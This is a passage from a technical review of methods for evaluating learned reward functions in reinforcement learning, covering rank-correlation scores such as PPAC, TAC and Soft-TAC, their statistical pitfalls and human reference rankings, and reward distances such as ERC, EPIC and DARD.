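| 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 0.8% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 45 | 46 | under 0.0001% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 190 | 191 | negligible | 0.38 | 0.27 |

These thresholds assume no ties. According to SciPy's *Kendall's tau test*, the library uses an approximation when there are ties, but an evaluator can still get exact probabilities for a small set by computing the coefficient for every possible pairing of the two lists.

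Chance matters more when an evaluator screens many candidates. Among 100 rewards that order five policies at random, an average of about four will score 0.9 or more. Beating chance is also a low standard, since most candidates contain some information about the task. Telling a good candidate from a slightly better one is harder, and a short ranking has too few possible scores for this. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem for metrics that ranked 14 translation systems. Pairwise accuracy could take 92 values, but the 21 metrics had only 11 distinct scores among them, including a five-way tie.

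Their remedy, soft pairwise accuracy, also accounts for how certain each comparison is. For each pair of systems, they compute one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric. A p-value near 0 means strong evidence that one system is better, a value near 1 means the same for the other, and 0.5 means no difference. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. With this method, the 21 metrics all had different scores. The same method would work for policies, with p-values computed from their rollouts. If the reference clearly prefers A to B (p = 0.01) but the candidate's rollouts barely separate them (p = 0.40), the pair scores 0.61 instead of 1.

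More policies also make the estimate more precise. If the ranked policies were a random sample from a larger population, a rho of 0.9 on five of them would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99. On 20 policies, the interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.96. These figures use the Fisher transformation, a standard approximation that is rough when there are only five policies. Wen and colleagues found a similar gain in precision with language models. Under best-of-n sampling, going from two responses per prompt to five raised the correlation between accuracy and later performance only from 0.635 to 0.656, but reduced its spread across resampled test sets from 0.039 to 0.015. Part of this gain came from using more responses in total. When they fixed the number of human comparisons, longer rankings still helped under best-of-n sampling but brought no significant advantage when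 they trained the language model by reinforcement learning.

Scores from ranked sets of different sizes are hard to compare, because swapping two neighbours lowers rho by 0.1 with five policies but by only 0.0015 with 20. Wang and colleagues report a PPAC of 0.98 for the true reward in their grid world, with five policies, and 0.987 on the simulated robot, with 20. If all the errors were separate swaps of neighbours, the grid world would have an average of one swap per five rankings, and the robot about eight swaps per ranking. The robot's rankings would then have the higher rho even though a larger share of their pairs would be reversed, 4.4% against 2%.

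### Checkpoints from one training run

The easiest way to get 20 policies is to save 20 checkpoints, which are copies of one policy at successive stages of training. The probabilities and intervals above do not apply to checkpoints, because they are calculated for independent policies. Each checkpoint differs only slightly from the one before, and many features of behaviour change steadily during training. For example, as a walking robot improves, it moves faster and stays upright longer. A reward for staying upright could therefore rank all 20 checkpoints perfectly, even though it would give a high return to a robot that stands still.

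If 20 policies were in random order, the probability of a perfect match would be about 4 in 10¹⁹. But if a candidate's values only rise or only fall throughout the run, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, and the 20 checkpoints provide little more evidence than comparing the first with the last. The same concern applies to PPAC's chain, because Wang and colleagues produce each policy by slightly updating the previous one, moving from rejected behaviour towards the expert's.

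Policies from several training runs, algorithms and objectives give stronger evidence, especially if some fail in different ways. An evaluator who computes a confidence interval by resampling should resample whole training runs, because resampling individual checkpoints would make the interval much too narrow.

### Averaging over start states

PPAC computes a separate rho for each start state in the data and reports the mean:

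PPAC = (1/N) Σ ρᵢ

where ρᵢ is the correlation from the i-th of the N start states. A high mean can hide start states from which the candidate gets everything backwards. Suppose one candidate orders the policies perfectly from 45 of 50 start states and in exactly the reverse order from the other five. Its PPAC is (45 − 5)/50 = 0.8. Another candidate, tested on five policies, makes two separate swaps of neighbours from every start state and also scores 0.8. If the five bad start states are the ones where a car begins on ice, the first candidate could be much more dangerous. It also conflicts with the definition of policy preference that Wang and colleagues use, under which one policy is better than another only if it has a higher value from every possible start state. The lowest ρᵢ and the share of negative ones would expose the problem.

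Averaging the values before ranking the policies can give a different result. Suppose that, under the candidate reward, policy A beats policy B by 1 point from nine start states and loses by 20 points from the tenth. If all ten are equally likely, B has the higher average value, so training would favour B. But if the reference prefers A from every start state, the candidate agrees with it from nine of them, and the mean correlation is 0.8. Ranking by average value matches what training maximises, while the mean of separate correlations gives each start state equal weight, however large the differences in value there.

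Undefined correlations make the mean less reliable. Suppose a candidate gives reward only at the goal, and no policy reaches the goal from 30 of the 50 start states. The candidate ties all policies from those states, so those 30 correlations are undefined. If it orders the policies perfectly from the other 20, dropping the undefined cases gives a mean of 1, while counting them as 0 gives 0.4. Deutsch and colleagues show that when undefined cases are dropped, a metric can score higher by producing more ties. When they rounded a translation metric's scores into a few wide bands, the average tau-b rose sharply because many difficult groups became fully tied and dropped out. They hesitate to count such cases as 0, since that would penalise a metric for ties that the human raters also see. PPAC's reference has no ties, so 0 is a reasonable choice there.

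Adding start states does not make up for having few policies. A candidate that orders five policies correctly by luck from one start state will often do so from others, because the same policies tend to behave similarly. In the extreme case where the candidate's order never changes, a random reward still has a 4.2% chance of a mean rho of at least 0.9, even with 1,000 start states.

### What to report

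An evaluator should report how many policies they ranked and how many separate training runs these came from, since 20 checkpoints from one run and 20 unrelated policies can give the same coefficient. They should also name the coefficient and explain how they handled ties, including how close two values must be to count as tied and what happens when every policy ties. If the score is a mean over start states, they should also report how many of the correlations were undefined.

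The score also needs an uncertainty interval that accounts for variation in the rollouts, the start states and the choice of policies. *LEMUR* reports a spread with each tau, and on one simulated robot task the results for two learned rewards were 0.945 ± 0.012 and 0.567 ± 0.233. The second result corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 78% ± 12 percentage points. To check the effect of start states, *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the ranking from 500 start states with rankings from smaller, independent sets, using Spearman's rho averaged over 30 sequences of policies per environment. The order of the policies did not change substantially.

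The evaluator should also publish the table of ranks, with each policy's estimated value and a short description of what it does. With five policies, swapping any one of the four neighbouring pairs gives a rho of 0.9. Only the table shows whether the candidate reward function swapped two good driving policies or ranked a policy that stays parked above one that usually completes the trip.

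## Reference orderings from people

TAC takes its reference ordering from a person who watches recorded behaviour and ranks it. This is usually someone who knows what good behaviour looks like but may not know how to write a reward function.

### How TAC is computed

Muslimani and colleagues let the person either rank the whole set or compare only some pairs from it. The person can also call two items equal. The evaluator then orders the items in each of the same pairs by expected return under the candidate reward and computes tau-b over those pairs.

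Pairs that the person never compared don't affect the TAC. Suppose someone ranks A above C and B above C but never compares A with B. A candidate that ranks them A, C, B from best to worst gets one of the two compared pairs right and the other wrong, so its TAC is 0.

People can rank single trajectories or probability distributions over trajectories. A policy produces such a distribution when it runs, but a person can also rank one from a description, such as "nine trips in ten succeed and one ends in a crash".

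The reward function ranks this mixture, the risky policy from the driving example, above staying parked. Muslimani and colleagues expect that most people would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing. For a person with that preference, the reward function orders five of the six pairs as the person does, and TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Without the mixture, this fault would go undetected, because the reward function orders the three single outcomes correctly and would score 1. With the mixture included, a reward function that keeps 10 for success and 0 for parking matches the person's ordering only if its reward for a crash is below −90. At −100, for example, the mixture has an expected return of −1 and TAC rises to 1. Including mixtures therefore tests how heavily the reward function weighs one outcome against another, as well as how it orders them. However, the references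 in both TAC user studies contain only single trajectories.

### Choosing the trajectories

If all the trajectories come from one region of the environment, TAC can miss errors elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend using qualitatively different behaviours and suggest collecting them from agents partly trained on different reward functions. Human demonstrations would also work.

Their supplement describes a narrower procedure for the 12 trajectories in their user study. They partly trained agents on the task's evaluation metric, sorted the runs into low, medium and high scores, and drew four from each group. These runs vary in how well the agent does the task, but they may not include what an agent would do if it pursued a faulty reward, such as standing beside the water and never eating. If no trajectory contains this behaviour, rewarding it doesn't lower a candidate's rank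 correlation.

The sets of 12 and 1,200 trajectories came from the same procedure, so comparing them measures the effect of the number of trajectories but not of their source. The average correlation of 0.83 was a Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this means that the small and large sets put about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order.

Rating items individually takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked people to rate clips of simulated robots on a scale of their own choosing. Most participants rated 159 clips of Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target. Comparing every pair directly would have taken 12,561 judgements. However, between 11% and 27% of each person's pairs were tied.

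Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested how many comparisons TAC needs by recomputing it on random subsets of 25 to 100 preferences, drawn from 118 about driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The average score barely changed, and they conclude that TAC is robust to small datasets. But the average over many random subsets should stay the same whatever their size. An evaluator has only one subset, so the spread between subsets matters more. If the pairs were independent, the estimate for a reward with a true TAC of 0.6 would have a standard deviation of 0.16 on 25 pairs and 0.08 on 100.

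*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* reports a less favourable figure from the same game. Its TAC filter needed about 100 preferences to do clearly better than chance, but the system collected only 10 per round for at most four rounds. The filter therefore probably contributed little to the agents the system produced.

### Choosing between two rewards

In the 2025 user study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. The agent in this grid world can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with 10% probability at each step. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

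Participants reviewed a ranking of 12 trajectories from a "domain expert" and then chose between pairs of reward functions. In one condition they saw only the reward functions. In another they also saw each reward's TAC, and in a third they saw TAC and a plot of the two rankings side by side. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the task metric.

Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without TAC, 93% with it and 95% with TAC and the plot. Without TAC, 55% of participants did no better than chance. They rated their mental workload at 3.2 out of 7 without TAC and 2.0 with it. They took about half as long with TAC, but this difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

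Muslimani and colleagues produced the ranking in this study from the task metric rather than asking an expert, and they used the same metric to decide which reward was better. The result shows that engineers make good use of an accurate score, but it gives no evidence on whether a person's ranking would make the score accurate.

Most of the choices were also between a reward that could work and one that almost never did. In 11 of the 12 pairs listed, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, against 30 to 52 for the better one. Such failures are hard to see in the reward functions. Two of the functions differed in only one of their four numbers, 0 against 1.5, but their average scores were 31.6 and 1.2.

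### Tuning a reward for Lunar Lander

The 2026 study by Muslimani, Du and colleagues used a real person's judgements and a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, including distance to the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any rewards or scores. Eleven practitioners then reviewed 15 of these pairs and set the eight weights.

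After every change, all participants saw each trajectory's return under their current weights, and six also saw TAC. The other five could have counted the agreements themselves, so the experiment tested the benefit of having the count done for them.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. The average rate of landing on the pad was 0.63 for participants with TAC and 0.20 for those without (one-sided p = 0.042). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Participants with TAC also reported a lower workload, 2.8 against 4.1 out of 7 (p = 0.018).

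The individual results are less tidy than the averages.

| Who set the reward | TAC | Landing success |
|---|---|---|
| Participant with TAC | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Participant with TAC | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Participant with TAC | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Participant with TAC | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Participant without TAC | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Participant without TAC | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Participant with TAC | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Default reward | 0.62 | 1.00 |
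| Participant without TAC | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Participant with TAC | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Participant without TAC | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Participant without TAC | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Over the 11 participants, tau-b between TAC and landing success is 0.51. Most of this correlation comes from the rewards with a TAC below 0.62, none of which ever produced a landing on the pad. Among pairs of the six participants' rewards that did produce landings, the reward with the higher TAC was more successful in six pairs and less successful in seven. Six rewards are too few to establish much, but here TAC separated unworkable rewards from workable ones without ranking the workable ones by success.

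The designer of the reward with a TAC of 0.73 assigned a weight of 1,000 to a safe landing and zero to everything else. This reward ranks the recorded clips well but gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. The default reward has a lower TAC, but it gives feedback throughout the flight, and its agents landed on the pad every time.

The expert's preferences also covered more than landing. The expert preferred a lander that crashed quickly and saved fuel to one that hovered before crashing. A reward that orders such a pair the other way gets a lower TAC, although this may not affect how often a trained agent lands.

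### Soft-TAC: training on the coefficient

Participants changed their weights an average of 44 times with TAC and 50 times without it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues therefore looked for a way to learn the weights automatically. TAC itself is unsuitable for gradient-based training, because a very small change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score stays the same and its gradient is zero.

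Their solution, Soft-TAC, replaces the count of correct and incorrect pairs with a smooth function:

Soft-TAC = average over all pairs of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories under the reward being trained. The label y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. With α = 1, a correctly ordered pair contributes 0.46 if the returns differ by 0.5, and 0.995 if they differ by 3. As α grows, the contribution of every correctly ordered pair approaches 1 and that of every incorrectly ordered pair approaches −1, so without ties the average approaches Kendall's tau. Training minimises 1 − Soft-TAC.

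The usual alternative is cross-entropy, a loss that converts the difference in returns into a probability that the person prefers each trajectory. Its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, so one mislabelled pair can keep pulling the reward in the wrong direction. Soft-TAC's penalty levels off, so a pair whose label the reward strongly contradicts has almost no influence on training. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, training may never correct the reward.

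Muslimani, Du and colleagues prove that Soft-TAC tolerates random labelling errors under certain conditions. Let L be a pair's loss with the correct label. With the wrong label the loss is 2 − L, because the two always add up to 2. If the label is wrong with probability η, the expected loss is

(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η

As long as η is below one half, reducing L also reduces the expected loss. If the probability varies between pairs, some pairs get more weight than others, but a reward that orders every pair correctly still minimises every term.

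The proof therefore requires that the model can represent such a reward, and that every label is more likely to be right than wrong. It also assumes unlimited data and lets α go to infinity. The experiments used α = 1 and, in one case, only 118 preferences. On Lunar Lander, the learned rewards had TACs of 0.81 to 0.88, so none reproduced all of the expert's choices. Labelling errors could explain this, or the eight features could leave out something the expert cared about.

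The table gives one measure from each experiment. The p-values compare Soft-TAC with cross-entropy.

| Task | Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landing success | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Reacher | Final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 | 0.055 |
| Hopper | Final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo, fast | Lap time (seconds) | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 | 0.003 |
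| Gran Turismo, aggressive | Times off the track | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.002 |
| Gran Turismo, timid | Collisions | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 0.086 |

Soft-TAC had the better average on each of the first three tasks, but none of the differences was significant. On Lunar Lander it significantly outperformed the participants who had tuned their rewards without TAC (p = 0.04), but not those who had used TAC (p = 0.41). For Reacher and for Hopper, a one-legged robot that hops forward, the researchers trained a separate reward on each person's ratings from the study by Kharyal and colleagues. Neither loss produced a reward that came close to the default reward on either task.

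The clearest gain was in the experiment on fast driving, where the preferences came from lap times instead of people. Training adjusted only the weight for progress along the track, which Soft-TAC raised to about 7 and cross-entropy settled at 0.5. The two rewards ordered the recorded laps almost identically, with TACs of 0.970 and 0.965, but the agent trained with the larger weight was seven seconds a lap faster. TAC was therefore almost no help in predicting which reward would work better.

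For the driving styles, people ranked videos of races from most aggressive to most timid. Agents trained on the aggressive Soft-TAC reward left the track more often than those trained with cross-entropy, but they did not overtake significantly more or finish in better places. The timid agents were significantly more cautious than agents trained on the default reward, but they did not differ significantly from the cross-entropy agents on any of the four measures.

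All the timid rewards had negative TACs. Those trained with Soft-TAC scored between −0.27 and −0.24, so they ordered only about 37% of the pairs as the timid ranking did, yet their agents drove timidly. The scores were probably low because training could adjust only the weights for overtaking and collisions and could not make either negative. The overtaking weight ended at zero, its lowest permitted value. For every method, the researchers also chose the most timid versions of the trained agents for evaluation, which may explain some of the timidity.

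### Losing the independent check

TAC is a fair test of a reward only if the preferences it uses were not also used to produce that reward. After Soft-TAC training, a high TAC on the training pairs shows only that the training worked. Muslimani, Du and colleagues also used TAC to decide when to stop training, which makes the final scores even less independent. Landing rates and lap times remain a fair test, but measuring them requires training an agent on each reward, which TAC is supposed to avoid.

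Tuning by hand causes the same problem. Someone who changes eight weights 44 times while watching TAC is fitting the reward to the preferences, though more slowly than an algorithm would.

When an evaluator keeps some preferences back for testing, it is safer to hold back whole clips than random pairs, preferably clips from policies that contributed nothing to the training set. The Reacher ratings produced an average of about 9,900 pairs per person from at most 159 clips, so if a random tenth of the pairs is held back, almost every clip still appears in training. Many of the test answers also follow from the training data, because anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If a different person ranks the held-back clips, the test can also show whether the learned reward reflects the task or one person's habits.

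### Mistaken, inconsistent and disagreeing rankers

Random labeling errors lower the score of every good reward. If each label is wrong with probability ε, a perfect reward has an expected TAC of 1 − 2ε. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which learns rewards from users with different preferences, simulates human error by altering 16% or 28% of the labels. At those rates, a perfect reward would score 0.68 or 0.44 on average. If every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, all expected scores shrink by the same factor, so the better candidate still scores higher on average.

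Systematic mistakes are worse because they can favour the wrong candidate. For example, if the camera angle hides a robot's sideways drift, the person misses the drift in every clip. A reward that doesn't penalise drift may then score higher than one that correctly does.

People's ratings are often inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, using data collected for training language models. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. In the PluriHarms dataset, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be deliberate, since the prompts were not identical.

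How people watch the behaviour also matters. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, had 31 people judge the same 25 pairs of robot paths in virtual reality, in video from above and in first-person video. They report that the consistency of people's preferences differed significantly between the interfaces, and that participants were more confident in their judgements in virtual reality. Participants had to choose one path from every pair, even when they saw no difference. Kharyal and colleagues instead let people skip clips they were unsure about, which keeps some guesses out of the reference.

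An evaluator can estimate random error by asking the same person some of the questions twice. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences about robot behaviour, uses repeated answers in this way so that it does not mistake differences between people for errors. Suppose a person gives the same answer to a repeated comparison a fraction a of the time. If their mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, then a = (1 − ε)² + ε², and a perfect reward has an expected TAC of

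1 − 2ε = √(2a − 1)

If someone repeats 82% of their answers when asked again, a candidate reward function can be expected to score at most 0.8 against their ranking, so a score of 0.75 is close to the maximum. This method misses any mistake the person makes the same way both times.

Disagreement between people is harder to interpret. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, people familiar with the game agreed with each other on 78.5% of comparisons between racing agents. If they all shared one ordering and disagreed only through random mistakes, a perfect reward would score about 0.76 against each of them. If they made no mistakes and simply wanted different things, a reward that matched one person perfectly would score 0.57 on average against another. Asking each person the same questions twice would help distinguish these cases.

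Combining several people's answers into one reference can create new problems. Participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues used between 4 and 12 rating levels, so a rating of 3 could be near the top of one person's scale and near the bottom of another's. Averaging the raw ratings would mix these scales. Converting each person's ratings into an ordering first avoids this, but a majority vote over the orderings can still produce a cycle. If three people rank three trajectories A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. TAC assumes the reference contains no such cycle. A reward can match at most two of these three preferences, so its TAC can be at most 0.33.

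Muslimani and colleagues leave reference orderings from several experts to future work. Until there is an agreed method for handling them, an evaluator can compute TAC separately for each person and report all the scores rather than only their average. An average of 0.5 could come from a reward function that scores about 0.5 against everyone's ordering, or from one that scores 1 against half of them and 0 against the rest.

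## Reference orderings from a known reward, and direct distances

Benchmark developers usually write the reward function that defines success, so evaluators can rank trajectories by true return without asking anyone. The reference ordering has no labelling errors and can be as long as the evaluator likes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* ranks 500 trajectories per task this way, which gives 124,750 pairs, whereas the expert in the Lunar Lander study compared 148 pairs.

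When the true reward is known, the evaluator can also skip the ranking and compute a distance directly between the two reward functions. Some of these distances put an upper bound on the true value a policy can lose by following the candidate, which no rank correlation does.

### TAC with the true reward as judge

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* tests EARS, a method that produces a reward function without running the environment. Two copies of a language model discuss the task and write a small set of features as Python functions. EARS then generates "imagined trajectories", which are only lists of feature totals. A judge picks the better trajectory in each pair, and EARS fits a weight for each feature to these choices.

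The experiments use three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. Each task has two true rewards. The score is TAC with the true reward in place of the person, and all trajectories for a task share a start state. The main baseline asks a language model to write the reward function directly. EARS and this baseline use the same written description of the goal, which EARS gives to a language model that judges the imagined trajectories. One version of the description resembles what a careful person might write. The other is more detailed and was written by a language model given the true reward's code.

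The table gives average scores over three runs for four of the six true rewards.

| True reward | Realistic description: direct prompt | Realistic description: EARS | Detailed description: direct prompt | Detailed description: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, treatment cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
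| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did worse on the other two rewards. One adds a political penalty for tightening lockdown rules when infections are low. EARS scored 0.32 on it with the detailed description, which means it put about 66% of pairs in the right order. The other combines traffic speed with safe distances. EARS scored 0.20 on it with the detailed description and within 0.03 of zero with the realistic description. The direct prompt scored 0.27 with the realistic description.

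The large gap on the insulin health reward is the best evidence for EARS, although the direct prompt's score of 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29 over three runs. A more detailed description did not reliably improve the direct prompt's score, and lowered it on two of the four rewards in the table.

In a second experiment, the researchers wanted the true reward, not a language model, to judge the imagined trajectories. The true reward requires real states and actions, which imagined trajectories lack, so the researchers fitted a stand-in function to reproduce the true ranking of real trajectories and used it to generate the preferences. With 2,000 noisy preferences, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards.

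However, the researchers fitted the stand-in using the same 500 real trajectories that they later used to compute TAC. The training labels therefore contained information about the test ranking and about the environment, which EARS is meant to do without. The leak may be small, since it passes through preferences about invented cases into a handful of weights, but nobody can tell from these scores. Fitting the stand-in on trajectories from one training run and computing TAC on those from another would remove the problem. The scores in the table do not have this problem, because the language model that judged those pairs was given only the description.

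The 500 trajectories all come from checkpoints of policies trained on the true reward. Using a known reward removes errors from the ranking, but someone still has to choose which trajectories to rank. In the insulin task, for example, the true reward subtracts 10¹³ when the patient dies. If 10 of the 500 trajectories ended in death, a candidate reward that ranked every death above every survival, but made no other mistake, would reverse 4,900 pairs and still have a TAC of 0.92.

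### When states and whole behaviours disagree

*LEMUR* uses known rewards to compare two ways of checking a learned one. Its teachers are scripted, each with its own weighting of the components of the environment's reward, so the evaluator knows each teacher's true reward exactly. One check is the Spearman correlation between learned and true rewards over individual states. The other ranks six policies by return under each reward and computes tau between the two rankings. TAC is computed like this policy-level tau, but on discounted returns.

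These are the results for three learned rewards on Hopper. PbMORL pools all the teachers' preferences in one model, and FPbRL learns a reward meant to treat the teachers fairly.

| Learned reward | Spearman's rho, states | Kendall's tau, policies | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMUR | 0.945 | 0.914 | 0.856 |
| PbMORL | 0.512 | 0.347 | 0.343 |
| FPbRL | 0.648 | 0.933 | 0.933 |

FPbRL scores far below LEMUR on single states and slightly above it on whole policies. Six policies make 15 pairs, or 30 over the two teachers, so if each policy has one return per teacher, a single reversed pair lowers the average by 0.067. FPbRL's 0.933 would then correspond to one reversed pair and LEMUR's 0.856 to about two. The gap between FPbRL's scores on single states (0.648) and whole policies (0.933) is harder to dismiss.

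Such a gap can arise because a return adds up many rewards. Errors that vary at random from step to step mostly cancel in the sum, while errors that always favour the same policy accumulate. For example, two policies might each run for 1,000 steps, with the true reward favouring the first by 0.3 per step on average and having a standard deviation of 1 between steps. A candidate reward that adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 has a correlation of only 0.45 with the true reward over single steps, but would misorder the two runs less than one time in a thousand. A candidate that instead adds 0.4 to every step of the second policy has a correlation of 0.98 over single steps but always ranks the two runs wrongly.

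Discounting also affects the score. On a task where a robot arm closes a drawer, FPbRL's average score was −0.167 with undiscounted returns and +0.167 with discounted ones. Each run lasts 500 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the reward at the last step has less than 1% of the weight of the reward at the first. An evaluator should use the discount factor that the agent will be trained with.

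Policies trained by FPbRL made little progress on Hopper despite the high TAC. This result does not show which check better predicts training, because FPbRL also used a different learning algorithm and a fixed rule for compromising between the teachers. *LEMUR* recommends reporting both kinds of score.

### Correlating returns instead of ranks

With a known reward, the evaluator has the true return of each run as well as its rank. Gleave and colleagues used these returns in a baseline called episode return correlation (ERC). They compute the return of every recorded run under both reward functions, take the Pearson correlation ρ of the two lists, and convert it to a distance:

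D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfectly inverse one. Positive scaling doesn't change it, and neither does shaping if all runs share a start state and an end state.

If the start states vary, shaping can change ERC almost without limit. Suppose two runs start in state X and two in state Y. From each start, one run earns 1 and the other earns 2 under the true reward, and the candidate reward swaps these returns. The correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. Shaping both rewards with a potential of 10 on X and zero everywhere else lowers all returns from X by 10. The correlation rises to 0.98 and the distance drops to 0.10, although the candidate still ranks the two runs from each start in the wrong order. Rank correlation is less sensitive to shaping, but Kendall's tau on the same four runs still rises from −1 to 0.33.

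Gleave and colleagues found the opposite error on a task where an agent accelerates along a line to reach the origin from random starts. The ERC distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.56, when it should have been zero.

### EPIC: removing the shaping first

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the method that Gleave and colleagues propose instead, compares rewards on single transitions and first rewrites each reward function in a canonical form:

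C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

A is a random action, and S and S′ are two random states that the evaluator draws independently from one distribution. To see why shaping disappears, take a reward that consists only of shaping, R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and let m be the average potential of a random state. The expectation is then

γ(γm − Φ(s′)) − (γm − Φ(s)) − γ(γm − m) = Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

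which is exactly the opposite of R, so the canonical form is zero. The formula is linear, so any reward and its shaped versions have the same canonical form. EPIC then samples transitions from a coverage distribution, such as the runs of a random policy, and computes the distance D from the correlation between the two canonical rewards.

On the task with the moving agent, EPIC put the equivalent rewards less than 0.001 apart. The full set of comparisons took less than two hours, and a rougher version took 17 seconds. Another baseline searched for the closest match among all equivalent versions of a reward. It took 31 hours and still put the equivalent pair 0.58 apart.

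The next table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward in a maze, under three coverage distributions. The last two columns give the true return of policies trained on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Policies trained on the true reward earned −5.2 and −6.6, respectively.

| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture | Return, same maze | Return, changed maze |
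|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, EPIC separates the two that work from the two that don't, whichever coverage distribution is used. Gleave and colleagues designed the fifth reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy seldom goes there and an expert almost never does, so under either policy's coverage distribution, EPIC places Mirage closer to the true reward than any learned reward. Only a mixture of the two policies reveals the difference,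 because the expert part gets the agent past the wall and the random part makes it stray toward the remote state.

Coverage is also the key assumption in the main theorem about EPIC. Let π_A be an optimal policy for the true reward R_A and π_B an optimal policy for the candidate. Then the regret, the true value lost by following π_B instead of π_A, satisfies

J(π_A) − J(π_B) ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

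where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that no transition is ever more than K times as likely under either optimal policy, at any time step, as in the coverage distribution. If one of the policies makes a transition that the coverage distribution never includes, no finite K exists and the theorem doesn't apply. Mirage shows what happens when coverage is merely thin. A policy that stays near a rarely sampled state needs a very large K, so even a tiny distance allows a large regret.

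The bound is loose. Suppose every true reward is +1 or −1. Then ‖R_A‖₂ is at least 1, and no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if K × D is below 1/8. With uniform coverage of all transitions, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For nine states and five actions this is 405, and D would have to be below about 0.0003. The bound is mainly useful for showing that, with K fixed, regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in an environment where nobody has tested the candidate.

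A small EPIC distance therefore implies low regret, but regret can also be low when the distance is large. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy is equally good, so optimizing a wrong reward causes no regret.

### DARD: only transitions that could happen

The canonical form in EPIC pairs random states, so it evaluates the reward on transitions that are impossible in a single step. This is useful if the deployment environment might differ. It is a problem for a learned reward, because the neural network was not trained on such transitions and its output for them is close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

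Their distance, DARD, changes where the random states come from:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that a transition model predicts after a random action in s, and S″ is one it predicts after a random action in s′. Shaping cancels as before. The transition from S′ to S″ in the last term is not quite realistic, since S″ follows from s′ and not from S′, but the two states are at least close together. The evaluator needs the transition model, which can be learned.

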